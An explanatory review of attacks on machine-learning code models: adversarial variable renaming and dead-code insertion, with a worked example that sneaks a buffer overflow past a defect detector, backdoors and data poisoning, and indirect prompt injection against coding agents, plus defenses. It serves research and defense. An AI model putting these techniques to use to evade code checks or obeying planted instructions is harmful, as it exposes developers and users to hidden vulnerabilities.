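# Adversarial, data-poisoning and privacy attacks on code models

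## What is a code model, and what counts as an attack on one?

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input or produces it as output. Programmers mostly encounter code models through coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which provide the model in an editor, in a chat window or as an agent that can read files and run commands. Other code models run in the background, for example to scan every change to a program for security flaws before it is merged into the shared codebase.

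An attack on a code model is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave or to get private information out of it. Researchers sort most of these attacks into three classes. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Poisoning plants an unwanted behaviour in the model during training. Privacy attacks query a trained model to recover facts about its training data or the model itself.

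Research on these attacks is fairly new. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, reviewed 68 papers on adversarial and data-poisoning attacks. One was from 2018, one from 2019 and four from 2020, and the total had reached 52 by the end of 2023.

### What code models do

Some tasks ask the model to judge code and others ask it to write something.

- **Defect detection.** The model receives a function that copies a user's input into a ten-byte buffer without checking its length, and should answer "vulnerable". Devign, a common dataset for this task, holds functions from four large C projects, the Linux kernel among them, which a team of four security researchers labelled.
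- **Clone detection.** The model receives two functions, one that adds up a list with a `for` loop and one that does it with a `while` loop, and should answer that they do the same thing.
- **Code search.** A programmer types "sort dates from newest to oldest" and the model ranks the functions in a codebase by how well they fit.
- **Summarisation.** The model receives a function and returns a sentence such as "Computes the average of the positive values in a list."
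- **Completion.** A programmer writes the first line of a function that opens a file, and the model proposes the next few.
- **Work by a coding agent.** A user reports that the login test fails and asks for a fix. The model looks through the project, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again if they still fail.

Coding agents are the newest of these systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their development from Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot, through autocomplete tools to systems that navigate a project on their own. An agent runs a model in a loop, executing the model's output as a command and feeding the result back to the model as input. So an agent takes in a lot of text that its user didn't write and may never have seen.

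Much of the older attack research used smaller models, such as Microsoft's CodeBERT, that had extra training for a single task like defect detection. Those results may not hold for a large model running as an agent.

### Where attacks enter a model's life

Chen and colleagues describe a code model as a function *f* with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters *θ*. Training looks for the parameters that make the average error on the training data as small as possible:

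*θ\** = the *θ* that minimises the average of *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) over all pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*

Here *x* is a piece of code, *y* is the right answer for it, *D* is the training data and *L*, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from *y*. The three classes of attack target different parts of this formula. Data poisoning changes *D*, and model poisoning sets the parameters *θ* directly. An adversarial example changes *x* to increase the loss, without changing *D* or *θ*. A privacy attack uses the model's answers to infer what was in *D* or how the model works, also without changing *D* or *θ*.

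In practice a model goes through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A developer copies code from public repositories and websites | Publish altered code and wait for the developer to collect it (data poisoning) |
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns, for example by guessing hidden words in code | Train in an unwanted behaviour, if the attacker runs this step (model poisoning) |
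| Fine-tuning | A developer trains the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job | Alter the smaller dataset, or run the fine-tuning and pass on the result |
| Deployment | Someone publishes the model's parameters or offers the model as an online service | Publish a poisoned model under a trustworthy-looking name |
| Use | People and programs send the model code | Send adversarial examples, hide instructions in project files, or query for private data |

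One organisation rarely does all of this. A software company might download a pre-trained model from a public site, fine-tune it on its own bug reports and use it to check new code. If the model was already poisoned, the company now has that problem too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which planted behaviours survived fine-tuning by the people who had downloaded the model. It is the latest edition of the standard reference on these attacks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

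A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears during use only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. Vassilev and colleagues note that for models that classify and predict, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. Completion models can be easier targets, because the attacker can choose a trigger that programmers type anyway, and the victims then supply it themselves.

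The hidden instructions in the table's last row are a newer problem called indirect prompt injection. An assistant reads text in a file or web page and follows it as if its user had given the order. The attack enters at the same stage as an adversarial example, but the attacker doesn't need a subtle alteration. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to large language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) gives the same explanation for coding assistants.

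### What the attacks damage

Security engineers usually ask which of three properties an attack breaks. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means a system does what it is supposed to do, and availability means people can use it when they need it. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts 79 papers this way. Privacy attacks break confidentiality, adversarial examples break integrity, and poisoning can break integrity or availability.

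NIST's scheme is similar. It uses "privacy" where security engineers would say "confidentiality", and it includes theft of the model itself under that heading, as Yang and colleagues do. For models that generate text or code, it adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions a provider has put on a model.

The two schemes differ on what counts as an availability attack. When an attacker poisons a completion model so that it suggests insecure code, Yang and colleagues classify the attack under availability if the trigger is a pattern that occurs naturally in people's code, and under integrity if the attacker made the trigger up. This distinction seems odd, since in both cases the model keeps running and the victim gets the same bad suggestion. By NIST's definitions, an availability attack stops people from getting timely and reliable use of a system, and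 an integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants. Insecure suggestions fit the second definition with either kind of trigger. A clearer example of an availability attack is *DRAINCODE* (2026), which tampers with the material a model retrieves so that the model uses more energy to generate code.

Both surveys date from 2024 and are now out of date, but they remain a good guide to what people have studied. Chen and colleagues classified 56 attack papers, 40 on adversarial examples and 16 on backdoors. Their scheme has no category for privacy attacks, so the survey by Yang and colleagues is a better starting point for those. Neither survey gives indirect prompt injection its own category.

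Since then, reviewers have shifted their attention from the model to the system around it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) examined six open-source agents and found that the coding agents' defenses focus more on restricting what the model can do than on filtering what it reads. The literature on coding agents still looks thin by one count. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on agents, found eight papers in a search aimed at coding, browser and computer-use agents, and 71 in a broad search on agents and security.

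### Misuse and ordinary bugs

Two other problems often get lumped in with attacks on code models, and neither is one.

The first is misuse. When a criminal gets a chatbot to write ransomware, the model does what its user wants, and someone else is harmed. An attack on the model usually harms someone who relied on it or whose data went into it, such as a programmer who accepted a bad suggestion, a team whose scanner missed a flaw, or a developer whose password was in the training data. If the provider has trained the model to refuse requests for ransomware, the criminal has to get past the refusals first, and NIST does count that step as an attack, under misuse enablement. But that attack is on the restrictions, and the model still produces the code the user asked for.

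A model can also write insecure code with no attacker involved. Models learn from public code, which contains bugs. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites an early study that found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the programs Copilot generated, but warns that commercial systems have kept changing since. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that involve no adversary.

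A flaw that an attacker planted can look identical to one that the model learned from a careless programmer's code. Showing that an attack worked therefore requires comparing the attacked model with a clean one. If a clean model writes a certain flaw in response to 20 out of 100 prompts and a poisoned model does so for 60, the attack accounts for the additional 40.

### What the attacker knows and controls

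A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design, parameters, training data and any defences. The attacker can use the parameters to calculate how each small change to the input would affect the loss, then pick the most damaging change. Researchers make this strong assumption mostly to learn how much damage an attack could do in the worst case. It is more realistic for models whose parameters are free to download, though their training data may still be secret. Vassilev and colleagues call such in-between cases gray-box.

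A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, like any customer of an online service. The attack is easier when the outputs include confidence scores. If a defect detector returns "vulnerable, 83% confident", the attacker can try one edit after another and keep those that lower the score. If it returns only "vulnerable", the attacker has much less information to guide the edits.

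An attacker can also craft adversarial examples without querying the target, by training a substitute model on similar data and using white-box knowledge of that substitute. These examples often work on the target too. Of the 40 papers on adversarial examples in the review by Chen and colleagues, 33 studied black-box attacks and 7 studied white-box ones.

These terms describe what an attacker knows, not what the attacker can change. Someone who poisons public data may know nothing about the model that will be trained on it, and controls only a small part of the training set. The survey of 79 papers puts the realistic limit at 5% of the data and criticises some earlier experiments for poisoning as much as 20%. Someone who poisons the model itself controls the training run and has no such limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a document the assistant will read. In most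 privacy attacks, the attacker controls only the queries, which cost money, and a provider may ban an account that sends too many strange ones.

An attacker with only black-box access to a model can also copy its behaviour into a local model and study the copy. In one experiment that Yang, Fan and colleagues describe, such a copy raised the success rate of adversarial examples by 8% on average.

### How code differs from images and prose

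Researchers first developed many of these attacks on image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The numbers vary almost continuously, so the attacker can adjust them in tiny steps that increase the model's loss.

Code can't be changed in tiny steps. There is nothing halfway between the variable names `count` and `total`, or between `<` and `<=`. Prose has the same difficulty, but code is under a stricter constraint because it has to compile, and one misspelt keyword usually breaks the whole program. A method borrowed from images will therefore often propose changes that nobody could make, so the attacker has to search among those that leave the code valid.

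An attacker can change how code is written without changing what it does, for example by renaming a local variable everywhere it appears in a function, adding code that never runs, or rewriting a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop. Researchers call these changes semantics-preserving transformations. They make an attack's success easier to judge than it is with prose, where people can disagree about whether swapping a word in a film review for a synonym changed the review's meaning. If a defect detector correctly flags a function but clears it after a semantics-preserving transformation, the detector is wrong, because the flaw is still there.

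An edit to a program is also visible to anyone who looks, unlike a slightly altered pixel, so the attacker needs an edit that seems like something a normal programmer would write. Whether it does is a matter of taste and habit, which researchers find harder to measure than the size of a pixel change.

### Counting errors and successes

Three rates are common in this literature, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a defect detector checks 1,000 functions, of which 100 contain a security flaw. It correctly flags 90 of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound ones.

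The false negative rate is the share of flawed functions that the detector misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

An attacker then renames variables in the 90 flawed functions that the detector had caught, and changes nothing else. The detector now passes 63 of them as sound. The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, in this case 63 out of 90, or 70%. Including the 10 it already missed, the detector now misses 73 of the 100 flawed functions. Anyone who tests it on the original functions will still measure 10% and 5%, and so won't see this weakness.

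An attack's success rate depends on what counts as a success and on the total it is divided by. Dividing the same 63 functions by all 100 flawed ones gives 63%. Adding the 10 that the detector already missed without the attack raises the rate to 73%. For a completion model, the targeted inputs are prompts, and the attack succeeds when the model's suggestion contains the flaw the attacker wanted.

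A low false positive rate can mislead as well. In the example the rate is only 5%, yet one in three of the detector's alarms is false (45 of 135). If only 10 of the 1,000 functions had flaws, the same detector would raise about 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The same arithmetic applies to tools that look for poisoned examples in training data, where a "positive" is an example flagged as poisoned, and poisoned examples may be very rare.

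## How can renaming a variable change a model's answer?

Suppose a code model gives the right answer about a program. The attacker's job is to find a second program that does exactly the same thing and gets a wrong answer. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, set this up as a search. Let *x* be the program, *y* the right answer and *f*<sub>θ</sub> the model, and let Δ(*x*) stand for all the programs that semantics-preserving transformations can turn *x* into. The attacker wants

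some *x′* in Δ(*x*) for which *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′*) ≠ *y*

This attack is non-targeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer *y*<sub>bad</sub> in advance and needs *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′*) = *y*<sub>bad</sub>. The two attacks are the same against a defect detector, which has only two possible answers. The targeted attack is much harder against a model that picks one label out of thousands.

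Even for a function with three variables and a list of 10,000 possible names, Δ(*x*) contains about a trillion renamed versions. But checking each version takes only one query to the model, so the methods differ mostly in how they select the next version to try.

In all of these attacks, the attacker has to change a name everywhere it appears and can't reuse a name that already means something else in the function. Most methods rename only local variables, since code in other files may refer to anything else by name.

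### Why names sway a model

Programmers choose variable names to help other people read their code, so a local variable's name is usually good evidence of what a program does, even though it has no effect on the program's behavior. A model trained on that code learns to use this evidence.

In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested models that classify solutions by which of 104 programming problems they solve. One solution had a variable called `sushu`, which is Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters. Renaming it `maxindex` made the model classify the solution under the wrong problem.

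One explanation uses a distinction from research on images. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after any change the attacker is allowed to make. Variable names are useful but not robust. Training doesn't discourage a model from relying on them, because the loss falls just as well whether the model uses the logic of the loop or the word `sushu`.

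Yefet and colleagues provide more direct evidence with an attack they meant only as a baseline. Their target was code2vec, a model that reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name. Without looking inside the model, they used counts from the training data to find the variable name most exclusive to a given wrong answer, then put that name into other methods. This worked on 91% of methods for the answer `mergeFrom` but only 2% for `isEmpty`, so the weakness depends a lot on the chosen answer.

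### Following the gradient

Yefet and colleagues' main method, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), needs white-box access. DAMP keeps the model's parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would change with the variable's name, whereas ordinary training calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and then adjusts the parameters.

A name isn't a number, so DAMP represents it as a list *v* with one position for every name in the model's vocabulary. The position of the current name holds a 1 and all the others hold a 0. The step for a targeted attack is

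*v′* = *v* − *η* ∇<sub>v</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*<sub>bad</sub>)

The gradient ∇<sub>v</sub> *L* measures how quickly the loss would rise as the value at each position in the list increased, and *η* sets the size of the step. *L* here is calculated as if the wrong answer were correct, so lowering it makes the wrong answer more likely. For a non-targeted attack, DAMP uses the loss for the right answer *y* and adds the gradient instead of subtracting it.

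After the step, the list holds a mixture of numbers that doesn't correspond to any one name. DAMP renames the variable to the name with the largest number and queries the model. If the answer hasn't changed as the attacker wanted, DAMP repeats the step from the new name.

In one example, code2vec predicted `sort` with 98.5% probability for a method that sorts an array. After DAMP renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability.

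Renaming a single variable made code2vec give a wrong answer for 94% of the methods it had got right. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, were less reliable. Their success rate ranged from 17% to just under 90% across ten randomly chosen labels, and exceeded 50% for only two. DAMP can also add an unused variable and search for a name that changes the model's answer. This worked 78% of the time when the attack was non-targeted. Yefet and colleagues suspect it was less effective than renaming because a renamed variable usually appears in several places, while the added one appears only once.

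Random names, with the same number of tries, fooled code2vec 66% of the time. The gradient helped, but the model was fragile enough that guessing alone usually worked.

DAMP's attacks succeeded less often on two other models, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which are neural networks that process a program as a graph of linked parts. These models had to fill a blank in C# code by choosing the right variable from two to five candidates, and DAMP could only rename an unrelated variable. Non-targeted attacks succeeded 42% of the time on GGNN and 16% on GNN-FiLM, while random changes succeeded less than 5% of the time on either. Code2vec had about 200,000 labels to choose from, so it had many more possible wrong answers.

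Predicting a method's name is a very short form of summarisation. Success is easier to define for a name, which is either right or wrong, than for a full sentence, which can be slightly worse without being wrong. Chen and colleagues list one attack on models that write code comments, ACCENT, which also works by replacing names.

### Guessing with feedback

An attacker without access to the parameters can still search if the model returns confidence scores. The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, picks a variable at random, picks a new name at random and queries the model with the result. If the right answer had probability *p*<sub>old</sub> before the change and *p*<sub>new</sub> after it, MHM keeps the change with probability

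min(1, (1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>old</sub>))

If a renaming lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always keeps the change. If the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the ratio is ½ and MHM keeps the change half the time. Accepting some changes that weaken the attack stops the search from getting stuck where no single renaming helps but two together would.

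Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two models that sorted programs by the problem they solved, using 1,000 correctly classified programs for each. The attack caused an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads code as a sequence, to misclassify 71.3% of its programs. For ASTNN, which reads the program's syntax tree, the figure was 92.1%. ASTNN was more vulnerable even though it was more accurate on normal code, at 98.2% to the LSTM's 92.9%.

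They also tried an attack designed for English prose, which replaces words with similar ones. It fooled the LSTM on 92.5% of the programs, but only 11% of the altered programs that fooled it were still valid code, so the attack succeeded with valid code only about 10% of the time.

### Natural names, with a worked example

MHM can choose very strange names, and in one case it replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents ALERT, a method meant to choose names that a programmer might have used. ALERT changed the same variable to `queue`.

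ALERT gets its candidate names from CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns how values pass between variables. Both models were trained to predict hidden words in code, so ALERT hides a variable's name and collects the predictions. It keeps the 30 that the model's internal representation places closest to the original name. It then chooses which variable to rename first, as the example below shows with illustrative probabilities.

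```c
int store(char *input) {
    char buffer[10];
    int size = sprintf(buffer, "%s", input);
    return size;
}
```

The function copies `input` into a ten-byte buffer without checking the length of `input`, and a defect detector correctly classifies the function as vulnerable with probability 0.80. ALERT masks each occurrence of each name in turn, replacing it with a marker for "unknown", and records how much the probability drops. A name's score is the sum of the drops across its occurrences.

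| Name | Probability with first appearance masked | Probability with second appearance masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer` | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23 |
| `input` | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 |
| `size` | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 |

The detector relies most on `buffer`, so ALERT starts there. Suppose it has three candidate names. The probability of "vulnerable" is 0.66 with `text`, 0.61 with `line` and 0.57 with `label`. All three are above 0.5, so the answer hasn't changed yet. ALERT keeps `label` and moves on to `input`. Renaming `input` to `value` gives 0.52, and renaming it to `title` gives 0.46. The detector now classifies the function as safe, so ALERT stops without renaming `size`.

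```c
int store(char *title) {
    char label[10];
    int size = sprintf(label, "%s", title);
    return size;
}
```

Any text of ten or more characters still overflows the buffer. The attack took 12 queries: one for the original function, six for the masking and five for the candidates.

Taking the best name at each step can miss good combinations. Perhaps `text` and `value` would have worked well together even though neither was the best choice alone. When the step-by-step search fails, ALERT uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of partial renamings, mixes pairs of them, makes random changes and keeps the ones that most reduce the probability of the right answer.

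Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on defect detection, clone detection and authorship attribution (identifying who wrote a piece of code). Its average success rate was 39% on CodeBERT and 49% on GraphCodeBERT. MHM, choosing from the same natural names, reached 25% and 30% and needed about twice as many queries.

These averages depend heavily on the set-up. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports an average of only 20.3% for ALERT across three tasks, and describes a trade-off between how natural an attack looks and how often it works.

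### Adding code that never runs

Attackers can also change the program's structure instead of its names. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents GraphCodeAttack, which first collects the target model's answers on a large set of programs. The attack then searches the programs' syntax trees for small patterns, such as an `if` containing a comparison, that occur mostly with one answer.

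To attack a program, GraphCodeAttack finds the statement that contributes most to the model's confidence and inserts one of these patterns next to it. A second language model fills in the details so that the new code fits its surroundings. The new code can never run, so the program behaves as before.

Nguyen and colleagues compared it with ALERT and a version of CARROT that renames variables at random. The figures are attack success rates.

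| Task | Model | Random renaming (CARROT) | Natural renaming (ALERT) | Inserted code (GraphCodeAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 62.0% | 53.6% | 77.4% |
| Defect detection | GraphCodeBERT | 74.6% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 48.5% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 59.8% | 61.5% | 84.1% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 10.8% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
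| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 10.2% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

GraphCodeAttack's six results average 58%. The review by Chen and colleagues gives the average as 84.1%, but that is the attack's best result, on one task and one model.

The task seems to matter more than the method. The defect detectors were easy to fool, but they were poor detectors even on unaltered functions, where they chose correctly between two possible answers only about 64% of the time. The clone detectors were right about 97% of the time and were much harder to attack. LSTM and ASTNN showed the opposite pattern, so I wouldn't draw a general rule about accuracy from either pair.

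The inserted code also gives some idea of what the models rely on besides names. In defect detection, the most common patterns in successful attacks all involved control flow, such as branches and loops.

### Larger models and code search

These results are all dated. CodeBERT is from 2020 and is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might have learned to rely more on what the code does.

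Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Vulnerable Code Search* that renaming still works on newer models. Most code search tools use an embedding model to turn the query and each piece of code into long lists of numbers, then rank the code by how similar its numbers are to the query's. For a query such as "fastest way to load data", Wang and colleagues took an unrelated snippet and renamed its variables and functions until it scored as a good match.

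Like DAMP, their attack uses gradients, but it also favours replacements that resemble words in the query. They computed the changes on a small open model, CodeT5+, and then tested the altered snippets on models whose parameters the attack never used. Across 20,000 pairs of queries and snippets, including some attacks built on a second open model, at least 95% of the changes that raised similarity on the model used to compute them also raised it on the others. On Python code, the average gain was as large on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times bigger than CodeT5+, as on CodeT5+ itself.

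The effect on search results depends on how much altered code the attacker can get into the collection. Wang and colleagues measured this effect with the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right snippet comes first, ½ if it comes second and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. In their harshest test, each query had its own pool of code, and the attack altered a tenth of the irrelevant snippets to match that one query. The score of Voyage-code-3, a commercial model, fell from 0.87 to 0.10.

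A real attacker would rarely have that much control. In a second test, closer to a normal search tool, 20 queries shared a single collection of 500 snippets, and the attack added one altered snippet for each query. Nomic-embed-code's score fell from 0.81 to 0.67, but the right snippet almost always stayed in the top five. With only five altered snippets for all 20 queries, the score fell by about 0.06. Drops like these are a nuisance for a programmer who reads the first few results, but they could matter more for software that automatically uses the top one.

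The altered snippets also worked on large language models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro a description of a function and a set of candidates, and asked them to pick the match. Replacing two of the wrong candidates with altered ones cut accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on C++, for example, fell from 92% to 70%.

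This success on unseen models conflicts with an older result from Yefet and colleagues, who found no significant evidence that an example built for one model would fool another, even when both had been trained on the same data. I think the words from the query explain most of the difference. Wang and colleagues' gain on Nomic-embed-code fell only from 39 points to 35 when they dropped the gradients and relied on resemblance to the query, but it fell to 23 when they kept the gradients and dropped the resemblance. DAMP searches for a quirk of one model, whereas putting the query's words into the code is closer to stuffing a web page with keywords and should work on any model that is sensitive to words.

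Names can still affect a model's answer more than what the code does, as studies from 2019 and 2020 found. DAMP also still has some effect. Wang and colleagues adapted it to code search and ran it on OASIS, a newer embedding model, where it raised similarity for 978 of 1,000 pairs, though by much less than their own attack. They didn't repeat the MHM, ALERT or GraphCodeAttack experiments, so the success rates on defect detection, clone detection and authorship attribution describe CodeBERT-era models and can't be taken as estimates for current large models.

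### Would anyone really do this?

One fair objection is that many of these attacks would fail outside a laboratory, because someone has to accept the altered code and people notice bad names. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that poor names or broken coding conventions accounted for 21.7% of the patches rejected by two large open-source projects, Eclipse and Mozilla.

Four programmers rated altered functions from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). Functions altered by ALERT averaged 3.95, and those altered by MHM averaged about 2. The study was small and didn't test whether a reviewer would let the code through. The raters also saw the original next to the altered version, with the changes highlighted. A reviewer who sees only the altered version can't tell that a variable called `queue` used to be `buffer`, so the study may make the attack look easier to spot than it is. GraphCodeAttack's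 changes are more obvious because it inserts so much code. When it attacked CodeBERT's defect detector, the inserted code averaged 57% of the function's length.

Odd names also weaken the attack on large models. When Wang and colleagues did not require the new names to match the naming style of the original code, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost only 2 to 6 points of accuracy.

The attacker also needs enough access to the target model. DAMP needs the model's parameters, while MHM and ALERT need confidence scores, which a product may not show. ALERT draws its names from the public model that the target was built on, so the attacker has to know or guess which model that was. CodeAttack, another black-box method, needed 10.8 million queries for 1,000 pairs when Wang and colleagues tried it on Voyage-code-3. Developing the attack on one model and transferring it to another avoids much of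 this difficulty. Wang and colleagues' own attack did all its searching on CodeT5+ and needed only 1,000 queries to Voyage-code-3.

The most realistic use of plain renaming is probably the one Nguyen and colleagues describe, in which a dishonest contributor to an open-source project gets vulnerable code past an automated check. An attacker who can already put text in front of a coding assistant may prefer to write instructions for it instead of renaming variables. Some researchers have also used adversarial names as backdoor triggers.

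The usual argument for studying these attacks, even if nobody ever carries one out, is that they measure how well a model copes with harmless differences. Programmers rename variables all the time, so a defect detector whose output depends on whether a variable is called `buffer` or `label` will also make mistakes on code that nobody has tampered with.

I think this is a good reason to do the tests, but not to quote the success rates as error rates. An attack success rate of 54% means that a deliberate search found at least one renaming that changed the answer for 54% of the functions, not that 54% of ordinary renamings change it. Random renaming is a better guide to the effect of ordinary renaming, and the 66% that Yefet and colleagues measured for code2vec is still bad. But their test allowed several tries per method, with names from anywhere in the vocabulary.

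### Adversarial training

The main defense is to show the model altered programs during training, along with the right answers. For each training example *x*, the developer runs a quick attack to produce an altered version *x′*, then looks for parameters that make the sum of two losses small:

*L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) + *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′*), *y*)

The right answer *y* is the same in both terms. A model that relies on names will do badly on the second term, so training pushes it towards features that renaming doesn't change.

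Yefet and colleagues compared this with some alternatives on code2vec. The table gives the success rate of non-targeted renaming and the model's F1 score without an attack. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The undefended model scores 100 because the test used only methods it had got right.

| Defense | Attack success | F1 without an attack |
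|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100 |
| Adversarial training from the start | 31% | 95 |
| Adversarial training as a final step only | 86% | 85 |
| Masking the name that fits its surroundings least | 26% | 98 |
| Training with all variable names masked | 0% | 90 |

Masking every name stops renaming attacks completely, but the model also loses the useful information in names. Masking only the name that least fits the rest looks like the best trade-off in the table, but Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could look for names that fit in, as ALERT does. Adversarial training was about three times slower than ordinary training.

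Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training did less harm to accuracy. They added 2,000 MHM examples to a training set of about 39,000 programs, trained new models and attacked them again. MHM's success rate fell from 71% to 46% on the LSTM and from 92% to 55% on ASTNN. The LSTM's accuracy on normal code rose by about one point, and ASTNN's hardly changed. Adding more than 2,000 examples made the models more robust but less accurate.

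Some of the reported gains may not carry over to new attacks. Yang and colleagues trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT further on ALERT's examples, and the new models were right on 88% and 92% of the altered programs that had fooled the old ones. But those stored programs were built to exploit the old models' weaknesses. Yang and colleagues didn't run ALERT again on the new models, so a new search might still find other names that fool them.

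Training against one attack may also do little against another. Nguyen and colleagues tested a GraphCodeBERT model for authorship attribution that had been trained against ALERT. It got 96% of ALERT's stored examples right, but only 3% of GraphCodeAttack's and 3% of CARROT's. CARROT also renames variables, but with less natural names, so the model hadn't learned to ignore names in general. Training transferred better in clone detection, where models got at least 90% right whichever attack the training had used.

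Wang and colleagues ran the missing test on a newer model, CodeT5+, by retraining it and attacking it again. Training only for robustness weakened the new attack, but it also cut the share of queries with the right snippet in the top five from 88% to 43%. Mixing ordinary and altered examples kept search quality about the same and made the stored attacks much weaker. But a new attack built on the retrained model still worked well, and its snippets fooled other models too.

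## How can text in a project turn a coding assistant against its user?

A coding assistant sends its model far more text than the user types. When a developer asks for a password reset page, for example, the assistant builds the prompt (the full text the model receives) from several sources.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | "Run the tests after every edit" | The company that makes the assistant |
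| Request | "Add a password reset page" | The user |
| Open files | The existing login page and its comments | The user, colleagues or outside contributors |
| Retrieved code | Functions that resemble the task | Anyone who added code to the collection |
| Documentation | Setup notes or a bug report | The project's authors or a member of the public |
| Configuration | A file of rules on coding style | A colleague, or a stranger whose rules the team copied |

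An agent's prompt also grows with every file it opens and every command it runs.

The assistant joins all this into one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) for the model to process. It can label the parts, and training can teach the model to give the user's part more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces them. A database is easier to protect than a language model because a program can send it a command and a customer's data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command.

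Telling the model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request wouldn't work either, because programmers often put instructions in projects that an assistant ought to follow, such as "use the shared date library" or "run this script before the tests". An attacker's instruction can look just like these.

### Rewording the request

An attacker who can edit only the comments around a piece of code may still change what a model writes next. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* on three methods meant to make models write safer code.

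SVEN puts a learned prefix, made of numbers instead of words, in front of the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. SafeCoder trains the model further on 465 security examples, mixed with ordinary training data. PromSec improves the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It generates code with GPT-3.5 Turbo, scans the code for flaws, repairs them with a second neural network and turns the repaired code into a new prompt. It repeats these steps until the scanner finds no flaws or the method reaches its limit.

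The attacker in this test had only black-box access. Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments and descriptions in each prompt without changing the task. One attack inverted security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". Another turned instructions into informal questions like those a student might ask. They also tried removing all but one comment for SVEN and SafeCoder. For PromSec, they tried adding useless code or a comment with the claim that the program followed best practices.

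They first scored each method as its inventors had. On one model, SVEN produced secure code 93.7% of the time without an attack. Inverted comments lowered this rate by 13 percentage points, and student-style questions lowered it by 9. The same attacks lowered SafeCoder's rate from 89.0% to 80.6% and 86.3%, respectively.

PromSec's score seemed to improve under attack, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that messier input triggered more rounds of repair. They also distrust the score because it came from a single static analyser (a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it), and code that doesn't work can easily pass such a tool. In one case PromSec wrote a function that crashed because it called a nonexistent method, but two static analysers and GPT-4o all rated the function secure.

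A second experiment therefore used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests, short programs that run the code and check both that it does its job and that it avoids a particular flaw. The table shows how often CodeQL, a static analyser, found no flaw and how often the code passed the tests. Missing outputs count against the method.

| Method | Measure | No attack | Inverted comments | Student-style questions |
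|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| SVEN | Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | CodeQL finds no flaw | 64.8% | 71.8% | 37.3% |
| SafeCoder | Passes the unit tests | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | CodeQL finds no flaw | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| PromSec | Passes the unit tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

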